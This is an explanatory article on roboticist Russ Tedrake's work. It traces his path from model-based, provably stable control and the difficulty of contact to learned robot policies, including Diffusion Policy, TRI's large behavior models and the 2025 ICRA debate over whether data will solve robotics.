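# Russ Tedrake on learned and model-based robot control

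## Model-based control and its trouble with contact, 2004 to 2022

Russ Tedrake is a roboticist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), known for robot controllers that he derived from physical models and backed with mathematical proofs. From 2023 he led work at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) on robots that learn from human demonstrations. In 2026 he co-founded Walden Robotics to put such robots to work in factories.

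Every such robot runs a policy, which is a hand-written or learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. A walking robot's policy might receive joint angles and speeds and send motor commands many times a second. In model-based control, engineers write equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, and use them to calculate the robot's actions. Reinforcement learning can work without these equations. It improves the policy by trial and error, using a reward signal that scores each attempt. Imitation learning starts from recorded demonstrations, and its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains the policy to reproduce what the demonstrator did in each situation.

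Tedrake's first well-known result, in 2004, was a robot that taught itself to walk, so his career was not simply a move from models to learning.

### Toddler

Honda's ASIMO, the most admired walking robot of that time, kept its feet flat on the ground so that its engineers could treat the standing foot as fixed to the floor. Tedrake instead took his lead from passive dynamic walkers, which have no motors and walk down a shallow ramp powered only by gravity. He described the usual practice as using motors to cancel the physics and impose simpler motions in *Russ Tedrake*, an August 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He learned from the passive walkers that physics could produce most of a robot's motion. He calls a machine underactuated when it has fewer motors than ways to move, and he built an MIT course, Underactuated Robotics, around such machines.

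Toddler, the small two-legged robot from Tedrake's doctoral thesis, was a passive walker with a few motors added. All of the learning took place on the physical robot, which began walking within a minute. The learning settled in about 20 minutes, or about 600 steps according to The Independent. Tedrake, Zhang and Seung explain in *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes* that the robot learned while it walked, without separate training trials.

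The policy started from a blank slate, but Toddler could already walk down a small ramp with its computer switched off. In a podcast interview, Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), Tedrake recalled that he started the robot on the ramp with the motor commands at zero, then slowly lowered the ramp while the robot kept learning, until it walked off the end onto flat ground. In *Stochastic policy gradient reinforcement learning on a simple 3D biped*, Tedrake, Zhang and Seung (2004) credited the success to the robot's mechanical design and to a drastic cut in the number of dimensions it had to learn about.

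The learning rule itself is short. Write α for the policy's adjustable numbers. Add a small random change z to them, let the robot walk, and compare the reward R that it earned with the reward R̂ that it could have expected from that starting point. Then update

Δα = η (R − R̂) z,

where η sets the step size. A change that did better than expected gets reinforced, and a change that did worse gets reversed. The expected reward comes from a second estimate, the critic, which the robot learns at the same time.

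In *Lecture 22* of the Underactuated Robotics course, Tedrake (2009) used Toddler as his case study and spent much of the hour on which learning methods come with guarantees. He said that methods that learn only a table or function of expected rewards use data efficiently, but a tiny change in that function can flip the policy from "go left" to "go right", and the learning process may then oscillate or diverge. Toddler's rule avoids this because even a poor critic leaves the average direction of the update correct, as long as the critic's errors are unrelated to the noise z. A poor critic does make the updates noisier and the learning slower. The rule also searches only locally and may need a great many trials.

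Reinforcement learning once filled a third of Tedrake's robotics class. He recalled on Automated in 2026 that he "slowly weeded it out" because people did not seem interested. They thought that it needed too much data and would never scale. By the time he said this, reinforcement learning had become the standard way to make robots walk, and he attributed the reversal to computing power.

### What a stability proof involves

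The guarantee in that lecture applied to the learning process, not to whether the finished robot would stay upright. Control theory can guarantee that some systems will stay upright, and much of Tedrake's research after Toddler was about computing such guarantees.

The central tool is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every possible motion, the system must end up at the goal, as a marble in a bowl with friction ends up at the bottom. Usually V falls only when the system starts near enough to the goal. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the controller is sure to succeed, and the practical task is to prove that as large a region as possible lies within it.

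Take a system with a single state x, where x′ stands for its rate of change:

x′ = −x + x³.

The goal is x = 0. Try V = x². By the chain rule,

V′ = 2x · x′ = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²).

Since V = x², this equals −λ(1 − V) with λ = 2x². For x strictly between −1 and 1, 1 − V is positive, and λ is positive except at 0. So V falls everywhere in that interval except at 0, which proves that x settles at 0 from any start in the interval. At x = 0.9, x changes at a rate of −0.171, toward the goal, while at x = 1.1 the rate is +0.231 and the state diverges.

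Here the algebra fits on one line. For a robot arm it does not, and a computer has to find the factor λ. Sums-of-squares optimization does this by exploiting a simple fact: a polynomial that is a sum of squared polynomials can never be negative. To prove that V does not rise anywhere in the region V < ρ, the computer looks for a λ that is a sum of squares and for which

−V′ − λ(ρ − V)

is a sum of squares too. Inside the region both terms then push V′ to zero or below (a strict version of the condition rules out V standing still). In the example ρ is 1, λ is 2x², and the expression comes out as exactly zero, so the certificate has no slack at all. The search for λ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem, which means that the solver cannot get trapped in a poor local answer.

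Around 2009 and 2010, Tedrake and his colleagues developed a planning method called LQR-Trees. The algorithm computes a trajectory to the goal and adds a feedback controller, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), that steers the robot back when it strays. It then uses sums-of-squares optimization to certify a "funnel", a set of states around the trajectory from which the robot will reach the goal. Next, it picks a state outside all existing funnels, connects it to the tree with a new trajectory, and certifies a funnel around that trajectory. With enough funnels, the tree covers the states the designer cares about.

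Such a proof depends on the accuracy of its equations. If the real system in the example were x′ = −x + 1.5x³, the region of attraction would end at about 0.82, and the state would diverge from a start at 0.9, even though the proof covers that point. The controller also needs an accurate measurement of the state. If a sensor reads 0.95 with a possible error of 0.1, the true value may lie beyond 1, outside the region the proof covers.

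Size is another difficulty. To test whether a degree-six polynomial is a sum of squares, the solver works with a matrix that has one row for each product of up to three state variables. The matrix has 10 rows for two variables and 455 for twelve. For thirty, it has 5,456 rows and nearly 15 million distinct entries. A humanoid has more than thirty state variables, counting an angle and a speed for each joint.

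### The DARPA Robotics Challenge and Drake

Tedrake led MIT's team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest that the US defense research agency organized after the Fukushima nuclear accident and concluded in 2015. The team's robot was Atlas, a 400-pound humanoid from Boston Dynamics, and its balance controller solved an optimization problem at every time step. Tedrake told the Lex Fridman Podcast that on the first day of the final, someone forgot to switch off the program that worked the gas pedal before the robot climbed out of its car. The left foot kicked, the tailbone touched the seat, both feet left the floor, and Atlas fell out face first, because neither the plans nor the software that estimated the robot's state allowed for a robot sitting down with its feet in the air. He was more troubled by a fall a few days earlier, of a kind the team had never seen despite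 running its one robot almost without pause. He concluded that testing and verification were research problems in their own right, and that conviction shaped much of Drake, the open-source software he had started. Drake combines a library for optimization (including sums-of-squares programs), a language for describing a robot's software as connected blocks that must declare their internal state, and a physics simulator. TRI paid for a professional team to develop it, with loading a dishwasher as a test problem. The aim was a robot that could handle any dish in anybody's kitchen reliably enough to sell.

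### Why contact is hard

The fall from the car began with contact in the wrong place, and contact gave model-based control its worst trouble. Even in a system as complicated as an aircraft, a small change in the command produces a small change in the path, so engineers can approximate the aircraft's behavior near any point with linear equations. But when a robot hand is near a cup, moving a finger by a millimeter can determine whether it touches the cup or misses it, and whether it sticks or slips. Each case follows different equations.

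The number of contact combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible contacts. A flat foot seen from the side has two contact points, heel and toe, and therefore four combinations. Ten possible contacts, each on or off, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at every time step, so a plan of only ten steps could follow any of about 10³⁰ sequences. In *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models*, a paper from Tedrake's group, Pang, Suh and colleagues (2022) note that a hand turning an object in three dimensions can face trillions of contact modes. Walking robots have fewer combinations to consider because they mostly touch the ground at a few points. Tedrake said in 2020 that he would be "dead in the water" if a planner had to list every order in which a hand might come to touch a water bottle.

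He argued in the same interview that the governing equations are known and that a good engineering team can simulate them, though the usual assumption of perfectly rigid bodies creates paradoxes. For a rigid table on four equal legs, the balance of forces does not determine how much weight each leg carries. Friction depends on that weight, so the equations do not determine which way the table will veer when someone pushes it. He favored soft robot skins partly because soft contact spreads the load and makes the outcome change more gradually.

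Optimizers that try to avoid listing combinations improve a plan by following a gradient, the rate at which the result changes with each command. While a finger hovers above a cup, small changes to the finger's motion don't affect the cup, so the gradient is zero and the optimizer has no direction to follow.

### Why reinforcement learning coped better

By around 2020, robot hands trained with reinforcement learning could turn objects in ways that model-based planners could not match. This was awkward for Tedrake's group, which specialized in models. The group argued that reinforcement learning succeeded because its random noise smooths out contact.

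Let the contact force be max(0, u), where u measures how far the finger presses into the object and is negative when the finger hovers above it. For negative u the force is zero and so is its gradient. Now add Gaussian noise w of width σ to the command and look at the average force, E[max(0, u + w)]. The gradient of this average is the probability that the noisy finger makes contact:

Φ(u/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At u = −σ, one noise width short of touching, it is 0.16 instead of 0. Some of the random tries hit the object, and their average supplies a direction. The effect fades quickly with distance. At three noise widths the gradient is about 0.001, so the hand still has to start somewhere near the object.

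In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, with Tedrake as senior author, used this idea to test the popular hope that exact derivatives would give better gradient estimates than reinforcement learning's usual method. A differentiable simulator computes exact derivatives of the outcome with respect to the policy's parameters. Averaging them over noisy runs gives a "first-order" estimate of the gradient. Reinforcement learning normally uses a "zeroth-order" estimate, built only from the scores of noisy runs, as Toddler's rule was.

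The two estimates agree on average for the force max(0, u), but they differ when the outcome jumps, as when a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it. The exact derivative can be zero on each side of the jump, so averaging any number of samples gives zero, even though throwing harder improves the average outcome. The sampled derivatives are also identical, so the error doesn't show up in their spread. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the average derivative correct in theory, but a finite sample can easily miss the ramp. If a derivative is 1,000 once in a thousand tries and 0 otherwise, its true mean is 1, but about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

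They then ran both estimates on small simulated tasks. In one, a block pushes another toward a target through a springlike contact. The first-order estimate did better when the spring was soft (stiffness 10), but the zeroth-order estimate did better when it was stiff (1,000), which is closer to hard contact. In a friction task, the first-order method improved faster at first, then got worse within a few iterations as the object slid off the edge of a box. In a tennis-like game, where a policy with 21 parameters had to bounce balls to a target, the first-order method still missed many balls after training, while the zeroth-order method learned to return them. The last task used a double pendulum, which is chaotic. Over long horizons its exact derivatives varied so wildly that the first-order estimate was less steady than the zeroth-order one.

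The group combined both estimates in a weighted mix that relies mainly on exact derivatives where the two agree and on raw scores where they conflict. It did about as well as the better method in each task, and slightly faster in the friction and tennis tasks. These are toy systems, and Suh and colleagues say only that the effect might explain reinforcement learning's success on physical tasks. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) still cites their diagnosis as a systematic account of when simulator derivatives help, which depends on the smoothness of the task and the size of the derivatives.

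If smoothing was what helped, a model-based planner could use it without random sampling. Pang and colleagues compared random smoothing with analytic smoothing, which softens the contact equations directly so that a nearby object receives a small force before contact. They proved the two equivalent for simple systems and tried both on three planning problems. The table gives the lowest cost reached, averaged over five trials; lower is better.

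| Gradient used | Pushing on a plane | Two-finger planar hand | Allegro robot hand turning a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no smoothing | 31.64 | 18.49 | 44.68 |
| Analytic smoothing | 11.74 | 26.55 | 5.78 |
| Random, averaging derivatives | 11.73 | 17.87 | 8.42 |
| Random, using outcomes only | 12.86 | 18.29 | 28.21 |

Smoothing helped a great deal with pushing and with the Allegro hand. Exact gradients were competitive on the planar hand, and the researchers suggest this is probably because that task involves few changes of contact. The method in the bottom row is the most similar to ordinary reinforcement learning, and it did far worse on the Allegro hand than the other smoothed versions. Its estimates get noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

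These optimizers only reach goals close to the start. For harder goals, the group combined smoothing with a rapidly-exploring random tree, a classical algorithm that grows a tree of reachable configurations toward randomly chosen targets. The planner uses the smoothed model to choose which branch to extend and how, and the unsmoothed equations to compute where the object ends up. The group also simplified the physics by discarding momentum after every step, which lets the planner look further ahead. With analytic smoothing, planning took about 12 seconds for opening a door, 25 for placing a pen, 31 for turning a ball in the hand and 117 for picking up a plate with help from a wall. Pang and colleagues compared these times with hours or days of computation for reinforcement learning.

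That comparison somewhat overstates the planner's advantage. The hours of training produce a policy that can react to what happens, while the planner produces one sequence of motions, which the researchers executed without feedback. This worked well on a real pair of robot arms rotating a bucket by 180 degrees. When they replayed the three-dimensional hand plans in Drake, which does account for momentum, the errors were larger: balls rolled off the palm, plates dropped onto the table, and fingers missed the door handle. Pang and colleagues concluded that the plans needed a lower-level feedback controller, which they left for later work.

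### What he said about deep learning

"I use it heavily in our work," Tedrake said of deep learning on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, and he said that it had unquestionably changed what robots could do with cameras. But he thought it made it easy to get things working without thinking hard about them. He said that one could train a network to do routine matrix algebra but probably shouldn't, and he worried that students would get no immediate reward for learning the rigorous methods.

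He also asked what would have happened if Newton and Galileo had had deep learning and had given the world the weights of a neural network instead of laws of motion. He doubted that science would have come as far. "I want another Newton to come along," he said, meaning someone who would find simple models for complicated tasks. When Fridman suggested that AI systems might one day write such equations themselves, Tedrake agreed that learning was probably a route to them. He expected it to help with contact too, where a planner needs some summary of the countless combinations, and said he was "very optimistic that machine learning will get us there."

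In the same interview, Tedrake said that manipulation problems broke "a lot of the foundational control stuff" he had been thinking about, and that this was why they excited him. A Lyapunov function is defined over a system's state, and he no longer knew what the state of some tasks was. Someone buttoning a shirt doesn't need a full description of the fabric behind their back. Chopping an onion can produce a hundred pieces, each with its own position and shape, most of them irrelevant to the next cut. His second MIT course, on manipulation, took up these questions of perception and state, and his page at the Robot Locomotion Group, his MIT laboratory, gives his main interest as "bringing the rigor of systems theory to robot manipulation."

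Tedrake was already hopeful about data in 2020. He told Fridman that no single robot could operate long enough to encounter every possible situation, but that a fleet of similar robots might collect enough experience between them, and that TRI was working on this idea.

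## Imitation learning at scale: Diffusion Policy and large behavior models, 2023 to 2025

A fleet's shared experience is useful only if a policy can learn from it. Behavior cloning was the simplest method, but it had long been prone to failing when people solved the same problem in different ways.

Suppose a robot has to steer around an obstacle at position 0. Half of the demonstrators pass it at −1 and half at +1. If engineers train the policy to minimize squared error, and the policy outputs a, its average error is

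½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1,

which is smallest at a = 0. The policy with the best possible training score drives straight into the obstacle. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because their average is still 0.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews several fixes that roboticists had already tried. A network can choose among bins instead of outputting a number, but ten bins for each of six dimensions of motion make a million combinations. It can output a mixture of bell curves, but someone has to choose the number of curves in advance. It can also learn an "energy" for every action and search for the action with the lowest energy. Training this kind of network requires estimating a total over all possible actions, and errors in that estimate make training unstable.

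### Diffusion Policy step by step

Diffusion models were already well known for generating images from random noise. Shuran Song's group at Columbia University, working with TRI and MIT, used one to generate robot motions. Tedrake joined as an author when the team extended its original conference paper with a discussion of control theory and three tasks for two-armed robots.

For each training example, the computer takes a sequence of demonstrated actions, A, and the camera images that went with it, O. It picks one of 100 noise levels, k, at random, adds noise ε of that size to the actions, and asks the network ε_θ to predict the noise. The loss is

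(ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k))².

To act, the robot starts from pure noise in place of an action sequence and cleans it up in steps:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − γ ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k) + a little fresh noise),

where α and γ follow a fixed schedule. After the last step, what remains is a motion that resembles the demonstrations.

The policy avoids the obstacle even though it is still trained by squared error. In this example, if the noisy action is x and the noise has width σ, the best guess at the original action is tanh(x/σ²). At x = 0.3 and σ = 2, the guess is 0.07, close to the useless average of 0. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.83, and from there, at σ = 0.2, it is 1.00. While the noise is large, the steps barely favor either side. As the noise shrinks, they pull the action toward whichever side it is already on, so a start at −0.3 would have ended at −1.

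The network takes the images as input and predicts only actions, not future images, so an image encoder processes each view only once, however many denoising steps follow. Chi and colleagues cut the computation to a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card by using 10 steps at run time instead of 100.

The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes the first part of it before looking again and replanning. If it chose each action separately, it could pick left around an obstacle at one moment and right at the next, and jitter in front of it. Single-step policies also tend to get stuck where a demonstrator paused. But a robot that follows a long sequence without looking again reacts late. Executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of the tasks. Control engineers had long used the same scheme, called receding-horizon control, with plans computed from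 equations.

Diffusion Policy's discussion of control theory also connects to Tedrake's earlier work. In a system whose next state is s + a, a demonstrator who always chooses a = −0.5s moves the state to 0.5s, so the next action is −0.25s. A network that predicts both actions correctly must have learned, at least implicitly, how an action changes the state. Chi and colleagues show that in the linear case the ideal denoiser reproduces the demonstrator's controller exactly. They warn that prediction could become much harder when the system or the controller is nonlinear.

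### The 2023 results

The new method beat the best earlier ones, which dated from 2021 and 2022, by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks from four benchmarks. This improvement is relative, so a rise from 0.71 to 0.94 on a task with two blocks counts as 32%. The table gives success rates on physical robots.

| Task | Demonstrations | Diffusion Policy | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
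| Push a T-shaped block into place | 136 | 95% | 20% |
| Turn a mug over and align its handle | 250 | 90% | 0% |
| Pour sauce onto pizza dough | 90 | 79% | 0% |
| Spread the sauce | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Use a hand-cranked egg beater | 210 | 55% | not compared |
| Unroll a mat | 162 | 75% | not compared |
| Fold a shirt | 284 | 75% | not compared |

When someone moved the T-shaped block while the robot was heading to the finish, the robot turned back and pushed the block into place again, which nobody had demonstrated. But after missing its grasp on the mat, the robot sometimes repeated the same motion indefinitely, and it sometimes failed to stop adjusting a shirt it had already folded. The samples were also small. Fifteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%.

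### Why the results excited Tedrake

Toyota Research Institute (2023) announced on September 19 that it had used Diffusion Policy to teach robots more than 60 skills, including pouring liquids and using tools. Each skill took dozens of demonstrations and no new code. The institute aimed to teach hundreds of skills by the end of 2023 and 1,000 by the end of 2024. Tedrake, then its vice president of robotics research, said that a year earlier he would not have predicted "this level of diverse dexterity."

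Tedrake was most excited by "the rate and reliability with which we can add new skills." He also said that the policies worked directly from camera images and touch, using only learned representations, and so could cope with cloth, liquids and other deformable things. In 2020 he had been troubled that he could not say what the state of a half-buttoned shirt was. With a learned policy, nobody has to write that state down, and a planner does not have to search through the possible contacts, because the demonstrator has already chosen them.

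The announcement was company publicity and included no success rates to support the word "reliability". TRI published a much more careful test two years later.

### The large behavior model study

A policy trained on one task is brittle and may fail under new lighting or with an unfamiliar mug. A large behavior model (LBM) is a single network trained on many tasks, in the hope that this makes it better at each one. Engineers can then fine-tune it by training it further on demonstrations of one task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much the broad training contributes. Tedrake was one of the project's seven leaders.

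Their LBM is a scaled-up Diffusion Policy for a pair of robot arms at a table. Its inputs are images from up to six cameras, the positions of both hands, the opening of each gripper and a written instruction. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, turns the images and the instruction into numbers. A transformer then denoises a sequence of 16 actions. Each action has ten numbers per arm: three for the hand's position, six for its orientation and one for the gripper. The sequence covers 1.6 seconds, and the robot executes half of it before replanning.

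The training data came to almost 1,700 hours. TRI staff recorded 468 hours by steering real robots remotely and 45 hours in simulation, and collected another 32 with handheld grippers that need no robot. The remaining 1,150 hours or so came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories. The researchers weighted the sources so that the public data, though two-thirds of the hours, made up under a quarter of each training batch, and the 45 hours of simulation made up about another quarter.

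The team compared fine-tuned LBMs with policies of the same design trained from scratch on only the task being tested. They ran 1,800 rollouts, or attempts at a task, on real robots and more than 47,000 in Drake. For each real starting arrangement, the operator ran every policy in random order without knowing which was which, and used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects back in the same places. Each policy normally got 50 real rollouts or 200 simulated ones per task and condition. The team also tested the policies under changed conditions, such as different lighting and textures in simulation, or unfamiliar objects and a different robot station in the laboratory.

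Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned LBMs did better than policies trained from scratch in every setting, but the results for individual tasks are less uniform. The table counts the tasks on which the fine-tuned LBM's success rate was statistically better or worse than the from-scratch policy's. "Familiar" tasks were in the LBM's broad training data and "new" ones were not.

| Tasks | Conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
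|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar, simulated | usual | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 16 familiar, simulated | changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 familiar, real | usual | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 familiar, real (5 tests) | changed | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 new and long, simulated | usual | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 new and long, simulated | changed | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 new and long, real | usual | 2 | 3 | 0 |

On familiar simulated tasks, then, broad training helped mostly when conditions changed. The new tasks were hard; one required the robot to core, halve and slice an apple, wipe the knife and put it back in its sheath, which could take three minutes. Few attempts at such tasks succeed from start to finish, so the team also counted completed milestones. By that measure, the fine-tuned LBM did better on four of the five real tasks and four of the five simulated ones.

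The largest gain was in the amount of data needed. Barreiros and colleagues reported that LBMs reached the same performance with 3 to 5 times fewer demonstrations. In simulation, a fine-tuned LBM needed less than 30% of the data that training from scratch required. On a real task, setting a breakfast tray, an LBM fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations (about 34) completed more milestones than a policy trained from scratch on all 229. Performance on new tasks also rose smoothly as the team trained LBMs on a quarter, half and all of TRI's tasks, and then added the public data. The broader training mattered less when there were plenty of demonstrations of the new task itself.

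Without fine-tuning, the LBM was not consistently better than policies trained for one task. On real robots it was worse in three of eight tests, with no statistically significant difference in the other five. It often did the wrong task, picking up a different object from the one in the instruction. The researchers attribute this partly to their small language encoder, and say that early prototypes with larger language models did better.

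Some demonstrations began with a pause, and policies learned to pause too. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts at turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned LBM never moved. Removing the pauses from the broad training data made the robot start promptly, but the LBM without fine-tuning then attempted the wrong task more often. The team suspects that the motionless opening frames, where the scene looks the same whatever the task, had forced the network to rely on the instruction.

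Tests in simulation and on real robots could also rank policies differently. For moving a kiwi to the center of the table, the fine-tuned LBM succeeded in 82% of real attempts and the policy trained from scratch in 44%. In simulation the figures were 9% and 13.5%. Human operators allowed more time than the simulator did, but applying the simulator's time limit to the real attempts only lowers the 82% to 70%, so most of the gap must have another cause. A likely one is long pauses at the start, which appeared in simulation but hardly at all on the real robots.

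After the evaluations, the team found that a coding error had incorrectly scaled some of the broad training data. They did not repeat the real-world tests. In a smaller simulated check, the corrected LBM did about as well as before under usual conditions and better under changed ones, so the published results may understate what broad training can do. Training the same network twice also gives somewhat different policies, and the statistics don't account for this variation because the tests cover only the policies the team trained.

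Barreiros and colleagues later published the study in *Science Robotics*, with the same main conclusions. In April 2026 they released the outcomes of individual rollouts as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, which includes comparisons with other network designs. TRI researchers still describe these models as limited in unfamiliar situations. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues attribute this limit to robot data that covers too little of the world.

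### One policy for Atlas's whole body

In August 2025, TRI and Boston Dynamics showed an LBM controlling a newer version of the Atlas robot. Tedrake led TRI's side of the work. Boston Dynamics says the policy has 450 million parameters and takes in images from the head cameras, the positions of the robot's body parts and a written prompt. For each second of motion, it outputs 30 sets of targets for the grippers, hands, neck, torso and feet. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds, of which the robot usually executes 0.8. The policy is trained with flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. The network learns the direction from noise to a finished motion.

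The policy sends commands through the same interface that human operators used to record the demonstrations while wearing virtual reality headsets, rather than directly to the motors. That interface runs on Boston Dynamics' model-based controller, which keeps the robot balanced, so the network replaced only the programming of the task.

In one uncut video, Atlas takes robot parts from a cart, folds and shelves some of them, pulls out a low bin for others, then turns around and empties a second bin into a truck. A new prompt starts each of the three stages. Early versions could not recover when a part fell or a lid closed, so the team recorded people recovering from such mishaps and retrained the network. Boston Dynamics reports that the policies could generally run 1.5 to 2 times faster than the demonstrations without much loss of performance. The video shows that the robot could do the whole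 job at least once, but the company gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, and no comparison with policies trained on one task.

### How he explains the change

In the Toyota Research Institute press release about Atlas, Tedrake said that humanoids are valuable because they can do a huge variety of tasks in places that already exist, and that earlier ways of programming those tasks "simply could not scale." In a statement carried by Assembly Magazine, he said that with LBMs, people add skills by demonstration, and stronger models need fewer demonstrations. The study of the two-armed robots supports the claim about fewer demonstrations, at least for fine-tuned models. His argument is about the effort of programming each new task, and it is compatible with what he had said about the value of physical models.

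He gave a more personal account on Automated in 2026, when he was starting his own company. He said that machine learning now works far better than anyone can explain. In walking, for example, engineers train a simulated robot on stairs, bumps and a handful of other variations, and "somehow" that is enough for the real robot to walk over almost anything. Nobody had expected it to be so easy, he said. Roboticists used to design everything from first principles, but he said they were becoming "almost like behavioral scientists" because they now build things they don't fully understand and then have to probe them.

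In 2020 Tedrake had hoped for another Newton. By 2026 he accepted the approach of adding data and computing power, and saw no sign that it had reached its limits. But he still wanted to know why it worked, partly for his own peace of mind and partly because progress in the field might one day stall. He now expected to learn this by experimenting on the networks: changing the training data or the learning rate, measuring the activations, and observing the effects.

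## His case for data and the replies to it, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta ended with a debate on the proposition "data will solve robotics and automation." Tedrake spoke in favor, with Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke against. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, moderated.

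### The assigned case and his own

The speakers' boldest claims are weak evidence of what they believed, because their sides were assigned. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a blog post about the recording, each speaker had three minutes to argue the assigned side as strongly as possible, then moved toward a personal opinion during audience questions and closing remarks. All six ended up somewhere between the two sides.

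In his assigned role, Tedrake said that solving some problems might mean "discarding the models we have been building for a while." He half-jokingly counted successful demonstrations as a kind of data, since a person who sees enough of them every day starts to believe. His main example was a two-armed robot with simple grippers that had learned to core and slice apples. It adjusted its grip and cuts for apples of different size, firmness and shape, as MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* recounts. Tedrake said that as his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had once programmed by hand. He called this "what looks like common sense for dexterous tasks" and compared it to what scale had done for language and vision.

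TRI's work with Atlas that year suggests a limit to this claim, because people still had to demonstrate how to recover from dropped parts, even though they didn't have to program the recovery.

Tedrake's own statements were milder. "The solution takes a path through data," he said at the debate, which leaves room for models in the eventual solution. He told MIT CSAIL that solving robotics might take decades, that the field would probably need both data and models, and that it was not yet clear which would lead. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), a summary of the debate by Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, including Tedrake, appeared in *Science Robotics* that August.

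People on Tedrake's side of the debate also disagreed about methods. TRI's large behavior model is built around a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Rus argued that transformers are a poor fit for robots, and preferred designs that need less data and energy.

### Three objections

Kaelbling warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't" and said that safety-critical uses demand more than trial and error. Tedrake answers that broad training makes policies more robust, and the average results in the LBM study support him, particularly when lighting or objects change. But better average performance doesn't help predict when a policy will fail. In the same study, a fine-tuned policy often failed to move at all on one task, and the team had to work out why afterward.

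Billard objected that text and pictures are plentiful, but recordings of robots at work are scarce and the tasks vary endlessly. She added that more data helps only if it contains something new, just as students learn from well-chosen examples rather than from more of them. Tedrake is closer to her on this last point than he seemed in the debate. On Automated in 2026, he described his approach as using every kind of data available, "but then filtering very thoughtfully."

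Park asked what it would take to win with data, pointing to the energy and water that large models consume. He also mocked the tedium of having people demonstrate tasks to robots: "Come on, right? We cannot be doing this." The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control. Tedrake can reply that an LBM needs several times fewer demonstrations for each new task, though it needs broad training first.

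Park also argued that a robot that handles more than 99% of cases can still do serious harm in the rest. Suppose a factory robot handles one part every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. At 99% reliability it fails about ten times a shift, and at 99.9% about once. At 99.99% it fails about once in ten shifts, which may be tolerable if it only drops a bracket, but not if it hits someone. A single robot also has too few of these rare failures to learn from them easily. A hundred robots on the same job would have about ten per shift, which is the reasoning behind the shared fleet experience that Tedrake described in 2020. Sharing experience helps only if the factory can tolerate the first failures.

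### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg quantified Billard's point about scarcity. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an essay that accompanied his *Science Robotics* editorial, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. He gave the same figure for text alone in an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

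The text-only version is easy to check. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. That is roughly 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Potter (2026) says in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens.

The useful data for training robots is video paired with the commands that moved the robot. Goldberg estimated that the largest such collection holds about one year of data, which many people and robots gathered in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on. TRI's broad training set has almost 1,700 hours of data, or about ten weeks.

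The argument's premises are that robots will need about as much data of their own as language models needed, and that people will keep collecting it at the present rate. Goldberg does not really hold the second, since his essay is about how to collect data faster. In principle, 100,000 robots running around the clock would close the gap in a year, but nobody will buy that many until they are useful.

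Goldberg proposes making robots useful first with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one at a time. Engineers add learning where it helps, and the working robots collect the data. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines had gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he too has a commercial interest in his proposal. He also accepts that learning without hand-built models will win eventually, and disputes only how soon.

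### Starting from a base model

Tedrake rejects the first premise, that robots have to learn everything from robot data. He said on Automated that engineers can start with a base model that others have trained on internet-scale text, images or video. He said such a model already has a lot of common sense about the world but still needs to learn to output robot actions. Robot data is used to "build a bridge" from what the model knows to what the robot should do.

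As evidence, he suggested giving a video generator such as Google's Veo 3 a photograph of his robot and asking for a video of it doing some dexterous task. The result, he said, would be pretty good. A model that can generate such a video must already contain a good deal of information about the task, and engineers then have to train it to produce robot trajectories instead of video.

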